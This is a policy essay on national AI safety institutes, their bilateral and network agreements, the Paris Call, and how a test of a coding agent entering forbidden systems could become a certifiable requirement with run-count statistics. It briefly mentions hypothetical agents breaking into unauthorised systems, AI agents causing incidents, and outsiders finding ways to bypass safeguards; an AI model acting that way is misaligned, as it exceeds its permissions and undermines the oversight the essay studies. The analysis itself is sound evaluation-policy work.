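# Technical exchange between national AI safety institutes as a basis for certification and audit

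## National AI safety institutes, and what certification and audit mean

An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that tests advanced AI models and researches how to test them. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, around the time of the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten other countries that have since set up something similar. Several institutes already test models together and share methods. It is not yet clear whether that exchange could support certificates and audits that more than one country accepts. That depends on what the institutes are legally allowed to do, and on what is meant by terms such as "audit" and "certification", which people in AI policy often use loosely.

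### What the institutes do

The core of the work is evaluation: tests that measure what a model or system can do or how it behaves. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, put the British, American and Japanese bodies in one group. All three are technical government institutions with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI, and none has regulatory powers. Around their evaluations they do research, help to write standards and act as a link between governments and companies. Other jurisdictions copied the idea with variations, and the survey gives this picture for late 2024:

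| Jurisdiction and body | Activities | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| UK, AI Safety Institute | Evaluations, research, international coordination | £100 million until 2030 |
| US, AI Safety Institute | Evaluations, developing and setting standards | $10 million for 2024/2025 |
| Japan, AI Safety Institute | Evaluations, developing standards | Unclear |
| EU, AI Office | Codes of practice, regulation, evaluations | €46.5 million to set up |
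| Singapore, Digital Trust Centre | Research | $37 million to set up, in 2022 |
| Canada, AI Safety Institute | Evaluations | C$50 million |
| France, AI Evaluation Center | Research and innovation, evaluations | Unclear |

The gap between the two budgets has since widened. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026), the American body still gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget. That would put the British budget near $80 million a year, far above what the table suggests.

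The institutes differ more in legal power than in funding. The EU AI Office is a regulator as well as a testing body. *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, explains that the Office can demand information from developers, apply sanctions and rely on legal guarantees of access to models. The British institute has none of these powers and sees new models before release because companies choose to show them. In September 2026 it lost that access for 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite press reports that the White House had asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews.

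### The new names

On 14 February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the institute's concerns, and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, said that the institute's work "won't change". That was mostly true, but the new brief no longer covered work like the test of bias in career advice that the institute had published a year earlier (AI Safety Institute, 2024). In that test, a model steered a teenager with affluent parents towards diplomacy 93% of the time, and an otherwise identical teenager with poorer parents 13% of the time.

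The American change went further. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described the move as another sign of an approach that puts innovation first. Carvao (2025) saw a shift of emphasis from safety to secure innovation, and found Lutnick's wording somewhat contradictory because the centre was to uphold national security standards without letting them limit innovators.

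In 2026 the body changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It remains part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency. Its tasks, listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, are nearly the same as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". CAISSI still makes voluntary agreements with developers, runs unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, and helps industry write voluntary standards. It must also guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and secure US dominance of international standards. This matters to any European regulator who hopes to rely on American test results, because the office that would help build the shared methods must also oppose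 some of the rules that might use them.

### One claim and the documents it needs

A developer might claim that its new model gives an untrained person no material help in making a chemical weapon. To judge whether help is "material", the British institute compares how far someone gets with the model and how far they get with only existing tools, such as internet search.

A safety institute could test this. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the work in tiers. Automated question sets take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If the scores suggest a jump over earlier models, staff spend another week or two on manual work. Much of this is capability elicitation, in which testers adjust prompts, tools and settings to get the model's best performance. The deepest tier takes several weeks and can include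 a human uplift study, in which people attempt harmless stand-in tasks with the model's help and researchers compare their results with those of people using existing tools. The institute then produces a **test report** that gives the model version, the methods and the scores, and perhaps the finding that people with the model did no better than people with a search engine.

An audit starts from a claim about a model, system or developer and independently examines the evidence against stated criteria. The auditor, probably a private firm, would read the test report and then check matters that no test can settle, such as whether customers now use the version that the institute tested, whether the same safeguards are in place, and whether the developer left out unfavourable results. This requires auditability, which means that the developer keeps records and grants enough access for an outsider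 to check the claim. The auditor produces an **audit report**, which gives findings against each criterion and, in some schemes, a grade for how much checking supports them.

Certification adds a decision, which is a formal statement by an independent body that a defined object meets a defined requirement. The object has to be a particular version of the model with particular safeguards. A requirement like "no material help" has to be replaced with a specific one, such as "novices with the model complete at most five percentage points more of the stand-in tasks than novices with a search engine" (the number is invented). The certification body then issues a **certificate** that lists the object, the requirement and an expiry date.

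**Accreditation** is the usual basis for trusting a laboratory, auditor or certifier. It is a formal finding that the body is competent to do its work. In Britain, the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS) makes such findings. Its assessors would examine the people who judged the chemical weapons claim, not the claim itself, and the accreditation would list the kinds of work those people are competent to do. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that UKAS could "certify" (in stricter usage, accredit) firms that check AI systems, against requirements that the AI Security Institute helps to write.

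Certification and audit can both take place within one country. Under a **mutual recognition agreement**, each party accepts specified test results or certificates issued under the other's system. The agreement lists the bodies and tests it covers. A regulator who accepts a foreign test report saves the cost of repeating the test but still decides whether the result is good enough, whereas one who accepts a foreign certificate leaves that decision to the foreign certifier as well.

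### A test report is not a certificate

In its 2024 note on evaluations, the British AI Safety Institute wrote that it did not aim to designate any system as "safe", that its feedback came without warranties, and that it was not responsible for release decisions. It called itself a secondary check, not a regulator. In *Early lessons*, the institute added that the science was still too young for independent evaluations to serve as certification.

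In the weapons example, a single success can refute a claim of "no material help", but failed attempts, however many, support it only as far as the testers really tried. The institute conceded that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a determined actor might. It also keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests. I don't think this secrecy alone disqualifies it as a certifier, since examination boards also hide their questions.

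 But the boards publish the syllabus and the pass mark, and a certificate for a model would need the equivalent of both.

Those statements date from 2024, and testing has improved since. But Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press in November 2026 that there was still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world, even on tasks as simple as booking a flight.

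No institute appears to have a mandate to certify. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that Britain's institute would need a conscious political decision to widen its remit even to help companies become trusted providers of checks. NIST's list of tasks for CAISSI includes no certifying role. CAISSI does issue guidance, and in October 2026 it and two US security agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with AI agents. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists the use of independent external auditors among them. The EU AI Office can enforce the law, but that is different from certifying that a product complies with it. The evidence on the remaining bodies is thinner. Araujo and colleagues record no certifying activity in Japan, Singapore, Canada or France, but their account dates from 2024 and leaves out South Korea and Australia.

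### Where the proposal comes from

Under the proposal, organizations other than the institutes would certify using methods that the institutes develop. The institutes would hold a rolling exchange, with technical exchanges on a regular schedule and extra rounds when specified events occur, such as the release of a much stronger model. This would keep their methods similar enough that a result from Tokyo means roughly what it would mean in London. Auditors and certifiers would then write their criteria in terms of those methods.

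Three papers from the autumn of 2024 contain most of the elements of using technical exchange between national AI safety institutes as a basis for certification and audit. They were prompted by the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a forum of nine countries and the EU that is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

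*The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes the economic case for common definitions and procedures. It argues that proving a product safe by ten metrics in ten jurisdictions is often prohibitively expensive for a company. With a common approach, governments could measure safety the same way and still set different requirements, as they do for cars and aircraft. CSIS also imagined the institutes in the role of the US agency that crash-tests cars and gives them stars, with companies advertising that their models had passed. But a star rating requires a settled test, which AI does not yet have.

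Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) are more cautious in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. They stress that the Network does not set standards, though it can build agreement on good practice, which standards bodies may then adopt. Common evaluation procedures would also make it easier for companies to work with testers in several countries. In their view, the Network should not decide how much risk is acceptable, because that question depends more on values than on measurement.

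*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) offers three models for who should write the standards. The Seoul Declaration in the table is a statement on AI that ten countries and the EU signed in May 2024. ISO and IEC are the two main international standards organisations, and their joint committee on AI had 39 participating members at the time.

| Who writes the standard | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example |
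|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes of the Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for advanced models |
| The US and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for incident response and recovery |
| The ISO/IEC committee, with institutes as advisers | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

The paper treats these as parallel tracks. The Seoul group could draft a testing standard quickly and then submit it to ISO/IEC, which would give it the wider legitimacy the group lacks. But most institutes, especially the British one, would need a broader mandate and more staff. Working through ISO/IEC is easier to arrange because the process already exists, but each country has a single seat there, usually held by its national standards body, so an institute could only advise.

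Of the three papers' proposals, the Seoul model has held up least well. It assumes that governments are like-minded enough to agree on safety thresholds, which seems unlikely given the American body's instructions since 2025. The other two papers propose common methods with national thresholds, a more modest idea that would require less of the US government and fits the standards work it still supports. ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) reported that in May 2026 NIST dropped "Safety Institute" from the name of its industry consortium but gave one of the six task groups a draft standard on testing and evaluation. None of the three papers explains how shared methods would lead to a certificate that a foreign regulator accepts.

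### Why a continuing process

A single standard would be simpler but slow to change. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* notes that ISO/IEC typically revises a standard every five years, although the committee may start sooner. The AI Safety Institute's researchers gave language models 101 microbiology questions and saw accuracy rise from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. A test set in 2021 would have been out of date well before its first revision.

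Models also change after release, and so does the world around them. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons* lists three occasions for a new test: a model overtakes the previous best, its developer adds something significant such as web search, or outsiders find a new way to draw out capabilities or bypass safeguards. The last is a particular problem for certification, because the claim about chemical weapons could be true in March and false in June without any change by the developer. Testers in another country might be the first to notice.

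A treaty would meet the same difficulty if it fixed the tests in its text, and it would also have to accommodate both a regulator in Brussels and a British institute that cannot compel anyone. Institutes can begin technical exchange under the powers they already have, but they can end it just as easily. The Associated Press reports that CAISSI has stopped publishing its research and that Congress began to ask why in August 2026. Any partners that had based their certificates on American results shared voluntarily would have had no right to demand them.

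## Existing agreements between institutes

Governments began to sign agreements about their AI safety institutes in the spring of 2024. Most are short, and some are only a few paragraphs long. A certifier who wanted to rely on one would need to know who the parties are, what they exchange and how often, whether the agreement is binding, and whether it has any link to certification or mutual recognition. The table compares seven agreements on these points.

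| Agreement | What the parties exchange | How often | Form | Link to certification or recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK–US, April 2024 | Test methods, research, information, at least one joint test, possibly staff | "Ongoing", no dates | Memorandum of understanding | Work on testing standards |
| UK–Canada, May 2024 | Expertise, computing power, staff | Regular on standards, no interval | Statement of intent | Information about standards |
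| UK–Canada renewal, October 2026 | Knowledge of capabilities and risks, test methods, sensitive reports, possibly staff and coordinated tests | Regular, no interval | Government announcement | Standards "to enable recognition" of security practices |
| UK–Singapore, November 2024 | Research, safety testing | Unclear | Memorandum of cooperation | Work on international standards |
| EU–Singapore, November 2024 | Information, joint tests, tools, benchmarks, research | Unclear | Administrative arrangement | Work on standards |
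| International Network, November 2024 (nine countries and the EU) | Test methods, joint tests, guidance | Meetings, recently beside research conferences | Mission statement | Guidance for outside evaluators |
| Paris Call, November 2026 (six states, ten companies) | Test findings, incident reports, warnings | No timetable | Political declaration | Standards that national authorities set or recognise |

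None of the seven agreements is a treaty. In British practice, a memorandum of understanding records what governments intend to do but creates no legal duty, and the other forms of agreement in the table probably create none either. These agreements can still be useful because they give officials a reason to spend time on a partner's problems and give ministers a document to cite when the partner stops responding.

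### Britain and the United States

The first agreement was between the two oldest institutes, those of Britain and the United States. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's Technology Secretary, signed a memorandum with US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on 1 April 2024. In her statement in the UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024), Donelan presented the memorandum as a way to fulfil the commitments made at the Bletchley Park summit.

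The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises the terms of the UK-US partnership. The institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including the methods, infrastructure and procedures. They would run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, do technical research together and share information across all their work. They would also "explore" exchanges of personnel. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* describes the partnership more warmly, saying the institutes would "work seamlessly" and build shared capabilities partly through exchanges of expert staff. The British wording is the safer basis for planning because agreeing to explore exchanges does not commit either institute to sending staff.

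The promise to share information covers only sharing "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". Contracts probably matter most in practice, because institutes often see unreleased models under agreements with the developers. If a developer's agreement with the British institute forbids disclosure, the British testers cannot show their results to American colleagues, even if both institutes are willing.

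The memorandum is only distantly related to certification. The partners intended to work with other governments on international standards for AI safety testing. A common standard would help a regulator in one country understand a report from the other, but nothing in the summary would oblige the regulator to accept that report.

It is unclear how much of the memorandum still operates. The British summary gives no end date and no procedure for leaving. Both governments that made the agreement have left office, both institutes have new names, and the American one has new instructions. But the two institutes still belong to the International Network, and the Network's 2026 guidance builds on the American document NIST AI 800-2. They therefore still share some technical work, whether or not anyone considers it part of the memorandum.

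The interruption of British testers' early access in September 2026 did not clearly breach any item in the summary. The one joint test the partners promised was on a model already open to the public. So the deal never covered early access to new models, the most important thing the British institute received from the United States. A certificate that relied on this access would have depended on the goodwill of a few firms and the continued tolerance of the White House.

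### Britain and Canada

Seven weeks after the American memorandum, Britain announced a partnership with Canada, which had not yet launched its institute. The UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024) commits the two governments to create ways to share expertise for testing, make arrangements for professional exchanges and secondments, and share computing power. The computing commitment was the most concrete, because it specified that the British institute would share its allocation with the Canadian institute for joint work. The British institute had priority access to the AI Research Resource, Britain's public computing capacity for AI research.

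The partners also promised to exchange information about standards regularly, but did not say how often. They planned research with the American institute on "systemic AI safety", which concerns protecting the social systems in which people deploy AI. In the 2024 text, they promised to work towards a more detailed memorandum of understanding.

The UK and Canada renewed their AI security partnership on 13 October 2026, weeks after British access to American models was interrupted. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) does not mention the interruption, and the governments may have been preparing the renewal for some time. The renewed partnership covers standards, information-sharing and technical cooperation.

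The technical part comes closer than anything else in these agreements to the rolling exchange that certification would need. Britain and Canada will establish regular exchanges on the capabilities of advanced models, emerging risks, evaluation methods and good practice, though there is still no set interval and no event that would trigger an extra round. They will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. In 2024 the two governments had said that they would put measures in place for secondments. That they were still exploring staff exchanges two and a half years later suggests that secondments never became routine, though a few people may have moved.

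The partners will use "appropriate Five Eyes channels" for sensitive reports, referring to the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. This makes sense for a warning that a model can break into a power grid, but it limits what a certifier can do with the information. Such a report may inform an institute's judgment, yet an auditor could hardly cite it to a company or a foreign regulator. Singapore, Japan and the EU would probably not see it.

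Under the part on standards, the governments will collaborate on "interoperable standards to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices". The most important word here is "interoperable", which means that the standards can differ in their details as long as work done under one can count under the other.

On a strict reading, though, the recognition applies only to security practices. A British bank might, for instance, accept the way a Canadian developer protects its models from theft. Accepting a Canadian test report on whether a model helps people to make chemical weapons would go further, and accepting a Canadian certificate further still. A broader reading is possible, because recognising a practice in another country requires evidence that the developer follows it, and the natural evidence would be an audit report or a certificate. The announcement does not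 make clear which reading the two governments intend. They may not have decided, since they have yet to identify the priority areas for common international standards.

### Singapore's agreements and some looser ones

Singapore made two agreements within two weeks in November 2024, the first with Britain. According to *New Singapore-UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance* (2024), a release from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), Minister Josephine Teo and the British Technology Secretary signed a Memorandum of Cooperation on 6 November. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *Singapore and UK sign agreement to strengthen global AI safety and governance* describes the memorandum as capturing exchanges already active between the British institute and its parent department on one side, and Singapore's media and communications authority and the Digital Trust Centre on the other.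 The exchanges covered research, international standards and safety testing.

The staff had begun to work together before the ministers signed anything. This is encouraging because the cooperation may also be able to continue without the memorandum.

The second agreement, with the EU, was an Administrative Arrangement announced on 20 November in MDDI's *Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety* (2024). It provides for cooperation between Singapore's institute and the EU AI Office on the safety of general-purpose AI models, which people can use for many different tasks. Connected Automated Driving's *EU and Singapore strengthen cooperation on AI safety* (2024) lists exchanges of information and good practice, joint testing, the development of tools and benchmarks, standards, and research. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing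 models.

The EU arrangement has an advantage over the British ones because one of its parties, the AI Office, is a regulator. If the Office helps to design a test, it will understand a result from Singapore without a long explanation. It might then use the result as a reason to question a developer, or as one piece of evidence among several. But even after joint testing, the Office would have to decide for itself whether the developer had complied with European law, and nothing on that list would let Singapore's institute decide for it.

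Other agreements bring institutes into contact but give little detail on how they should work together. In the 2024 Canada–France Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, the two governments promised to collaborate on model evaluation and safety, alongside a joint call for research projects. The Australian government's *Memorandum of understanding on cooperation on artificial intelligence between Australia and Singapore* (2024) sets up a framework for civil applications of AI in general. Canada and the EU also have a Digital Partnership Council. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, and Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission chaired its first meeting in Montréal on 8 December 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership* (2025). Ministers could use a council like this to turn technical agreement between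 institutes into policy, which the institutes cannot do on their own.

### The International Network

Separate agreements between every pair of the International Network's ten members would require 45 texts. The members can instead agree on joint texts through the Network, but these can contain only what all ten can accept.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes originated in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), which leaders issued at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The signatories were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. All of them joined the network except Germany and Italy. According to CSIS, these two were potential members because they had signed in Seoul, but in September 2024 the US government announced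 that Kenya would take the last place for the time being. Germany and Italy are represented through the EU, as is France, which also has its own seat.

The Network began work in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as its first chair. Its founding text, the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), describes the members as "technical organisations". They are institutes and government offices that work on AI safety and evaluation. Their technical role helps them agree, because they can discuss a scoring method without first settling whether to regulate. But it also means that members other than the EU AI Office usually cannot commit a regulator at home to accept what they agree.

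The opening meeting produced more than most. The U.S. Department of Commerce listed the mission statement, a joint statement on risk assessment, findings from the Network's first multilateral test, and more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, which is AI-generated material such as images or audio. ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) gave the three areas of work as synthetic content, risk assessment, and the testing of foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt for many uses.

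A year later the members met in San Diego and gave the Network its present name, replacing "Safety Institutes" with "Measurement, Evaluation and Science". Britain became Network Coordinator. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new wording is also acceptable to a government opposed to safety regulation, and it fits a political pattern, since the British and American institutes had both removed "safety" from their own names earlier in 2025.

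The narrower focus on measurement probably helps the case for certification, because a body that also tried to agree on limits to risk might have lost its American member. A more practical drawback is that Britain's new role as coordinator relies on persuasion. The department described the coordinator as helping to shape rigorous approaches to measurement, but mentioned no power to make a member run a test, publish a result or correct a mistake.

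In 2026 the Network met in Seoul, alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning, and completed its first guidance on good practice. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published by the British institute, AISI, says the guidance is for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models independently of their developers. This choice of audience is significant because private auditors and certifiers could eventually include the advice in their criteria, whereas guidance written only for other institutes would improve the institutes' own tests.

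Members also published separate papers on open questions. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems as opposed to the models inside them. The French institute, INESIA, wrote about how to set priorities when time and computing power are short, and recommended that evaluators first work out what decision their results will inform. The Canadian institute argued that evaluators should publish as much as possible, except for details that could help an attacker or spoil a test. A certification scheme would raise all of these questions, but the Network has not yet turned the answers into common rules.

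The San Diego meeting took place beside NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference. Tying meetings to conferences costs little, brings in outside researchers, and lets the Network meet regularly without depending on political summits. But it gives members no reason to meet when a developer releases a model for which their existing tests are too easy. The next task listed is guidance on evaluating AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps with some independence. The subject is well chosen, since agents caused several of the incidents that worried governments in the summer and autumn of 2026, but the Network's account gives no date for the guidance.

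### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers, most of them by video. The meeting produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government calls the Paris Declaration. Unlike the agreements above, it has companies as well as states among its signatories.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six state signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. So did four research and civil-society groups, including computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's organisation, LawZero. The declaration remains open to other signatories.

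The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives a different list, which adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and leaves out Sakana AI. The Dutch list is almost certainly wrong about Japan. As ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026) reported, the Japanese government chose not to join, and its chief cabinet secretary said the next day that Japan should not prejudge any particular approach.

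The mistake may have come from someone in The Hague copying the attendance list. Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) lists the signatories separately from the countries whose leaders took part in the meeting. The eight countries it lists as participants, together with France as the host, are exactly the nine on the Dutch list.

If so, Britain did not sign either, but the evidence is weaker. 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham joined the call, offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute and promised to advance international AI standards during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. It does not mention a signature, but Downing Street published it about two hours before the Élysée published the declaration, so the omission proves little.

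#### What the signatories promised

The first commitment is to a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards, tools and methods. The signatories name the International Network as a body that can make methods and results more comparable. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository that could hold test protocols, benchmarking tools and results.

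An auditor could use such a repository to look up the version of a model that a developer sells, see what an institute found, and ask the developer to explain any difference from its own report. But the repository would hold only non-sensitive findings, so it would leave out much of the material on chemical weapons or cyber-attacks, where governments most want claims checked.

In the second commitment, on responsibility, the signatories undertook to ensure strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", under the oversight of those authorities and with independent third-party evaluation. On paper this is stronger than anything in the agreements between institutes. A national authority could recognise a foreign standard under this wording, and an independent evaluator could check a developer against it. But each authority decides alone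 what to recognise, so France could treat a Canadian standard as equal to its own or ignore it without breaking the commitment.

Developers made their own promises to disclose the capabilities, limitations and known risks of their models, and to build ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. The wording on outside testing is much more cautious. Developers will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators only where this is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already shows its models to one institute could probably continue as before and claim to comply.

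The third commitment is to share information about serious incidents and set up rapid alerts. This resembles the event-driven part of a rolling exchange, since an alert in one country could prompt a new test in another. But the signatories promised only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperation would help and what it should cover.

The published versions also differ by one word. The French and Dutch texts call for urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification", but the Canadian text omits verification. The omission may be left over from an earlier draft, and the Canadian text does include the later commitment to third-party evaluation. Still, auditors would care most about verification, and governments that hope to build on the declaration ought to agree on which text they signed.

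#### Who stayed out

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting but that the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Arab48 found no official EU representative among the participants, although France, Finland and the Netherlands are member states and EU law will apply to many of the same models.

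Only two of the Network's ten members, Canada and France, clearly signed the declaration, even though it relies on the Network to make test results comparable. Members can still help without signing, and some want to. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told the meeting that her country would use its AI Safety Institute to deepen cooperation on risk assessment and information-sharing. She also said that there could be various approaches to safety, including to oversight, which suggests that Japan objects less to joint testing than to committing to one form of supervision.

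The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft promised to support independent evaluation, but their government did not. If the White House again asked companies to keep new models from foreign testers, the qualifications in the text would let them agree without openly breaking their promise. Their signatures are still useful because the best-known developers have publicly accepted that outsiders should test their models, and customers or journalists can hold them to that.

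CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. The lack of enforcement matters more for certification, which could work without shared limits. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found neither a timetable nor sanctions in the Élysée's communiqué. Without a timetable, nobody can be held to a date for publishing test results. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, questioned how far the commitments could work without the two countries that lead in AI.

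### How close the agreements come to recognition

Members of the Network now routinely exchange methods. They meet, compare how they test and publish some of what they agree on, and by November 2024 they had already run a joint test. The exchange has continued through changes of government in the UK and the US and the renaming of both countries' institutes, which is better evidence of its durability than any of the signed agreements. It is also the easiest kind of cooperation to sustain, because no member has had to give up control over any decision.

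Most of the rest had not yet been carried out in November 2026. Britain and Canada had announced regular exchanges only a month earlier, and were still exploring staff exchanges and coordinated tests. The Paris repository and alert system had no launch date. None of these agreements requires an institute to repeat a test when a developer changes a model, or to tell its partners when it loses confidence in an old result.

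The British–Canadian renewal comes closest to recognition. Britain and Canada have named recognition as a purpose of their standards, and they have also arranged regular contact between two institutes that could supply the methods. The Paris Call has stronger language about compliance, but it lets each authority decide what to recognise. The EU–Singapore arrangement has the advantage of including a regulator, but it is not known to go beyond joint testing.

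The October announcement contains none of the terms Britain would need to accept a Canadian test result. If the two countries wrote a standard for testing whether a model can carry out a cyber-attack without human help, for example, they would have to name the laboratories whose reports qualify and specify the tests. They would also have to agree on what Britain may no longer ask for once it has the Canadian report, and what happens if one side comes to doubt the other's work. Even with these terms, the first gain would be small, because Britain's institute has no power to approve or refuse a model. It could skip a test that the Canadians had already done well and use the time for one that nobody had done.

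## Turning a safety rule into something that can be certified and audited

Britain could rely on a Canadian test result only if the requirement were precise enough for testers in both countries to reach the same verdict on the same model. Most promises about AI safety are much less precise. For example, on 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the signatories agreed to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

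No auditor could check that promise as it stands. It doesn't specify a model, define "access", or make clear whether one break-in in ten million tasks would violate it.

### From a promise to a requirement

Suppose a developer sells a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software for customers, and wants a certificate showing that the agent keeps this promise. The developer and the certifier would have to agree on seven points. The entries for the agent are invented.

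| Part of the requirement | What it settles | Entry for the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Object | What the certificate covers | Version 4.2, with its standard tools and safeguards |
| Hazard | What must not happen | The agent enters a computer system that it has no permission to use |
| Threshold | How often is too often | In 1% of tasks or more |
| Test method | How testers look for the hazard | Ordinary programming tasks in a simulated company network, with some forbidden systems left easy to enter |
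| Evidence | What the developer and tester keep | Settings and complete logs of every run, including abandoned ones |
| Decision rule | Which results earn a certificate | No break-in in 299 independent runs |
| Conditions | When the finding holds | Same model, tools and safeguards, and similar tasks |

The hardest part is defining what to audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a system of private audits for the companies with the most capable models. It warned of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor misjudges the risk despite correctly assessing the part of the company they examined. The auditor may see only the best-behaved of a developer's many models, or test a model before the developer gives it a new tool or loosens a filter. Components that are safe separately can be unsafe together. Good security around the product does little if a thief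 can copy the model from a poorly protected server and run it without safeguards.

For these reasons, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the company as a whole. Certification has to cover something narrower, because nobody can state a pass mark for a whole company. One workable compromise is to certify the agent and audit the company to find out what else it is running. The certificate for version 4.2 would not cover an unreleased model that the developer's own engineers use, perhaps with wider permissions than any customer gets.

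Some hazards are also much easier to measure than others. Testers can watch an agent enter a forbidden server in a simulation, but they can't stage a catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, defines catastrophic risk partly by a threshold of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. That threshold is clear enough for a court, but a tester would need a proxy, such as the results of a human uplift study.

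The bill's threshold is even harder to test. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) explains that a developer's precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. No number of test runs can determine whether they do, though it is a reasonable question for a government to ask.

The 1% limit in the example is easy to test, but an agent that meets it could still allow almost ten break-ins a day for a customer who gives it 1,000 tasks a day. A sensible threshold depends on how much people use the system and how bad each failure would be.

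### How many clean runs are enough

If an agent breaks in on a fraction *p* of tasks, the chance that it gets through *n* independent runs without a break-in is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester chooses *n* so that an agent at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of doing so, which gives the 299 runs.

A tester needs 59 runs without a break-in to say with 95% confidence that an agent's failure rate is below 5%. An agent that breaks in on exactly 5% of tasks has a 5.1% chance of getting through 58 runs without a break-in and a 4.8% chance of getting through 59. The same calculation gives 299 runs for a limit of 1% and 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%. The limit is roughly three divided by the number of runs without a break-in.

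The 95% means that an agent at or above the limit would pass the test no more than one time in twenty. People often misread it as a 95% chance that the agent is safe.

A rule that allows no failures also rejects many good agents. An agent that breaks in on 1% of tasks, a fifth of the 5% limit, would pass the 59-run test only 55% of the time. The certifier could allow one failure, but would then need 93 runs to support the same claim. The same agent would pass the 93-run test about 76% of the time.

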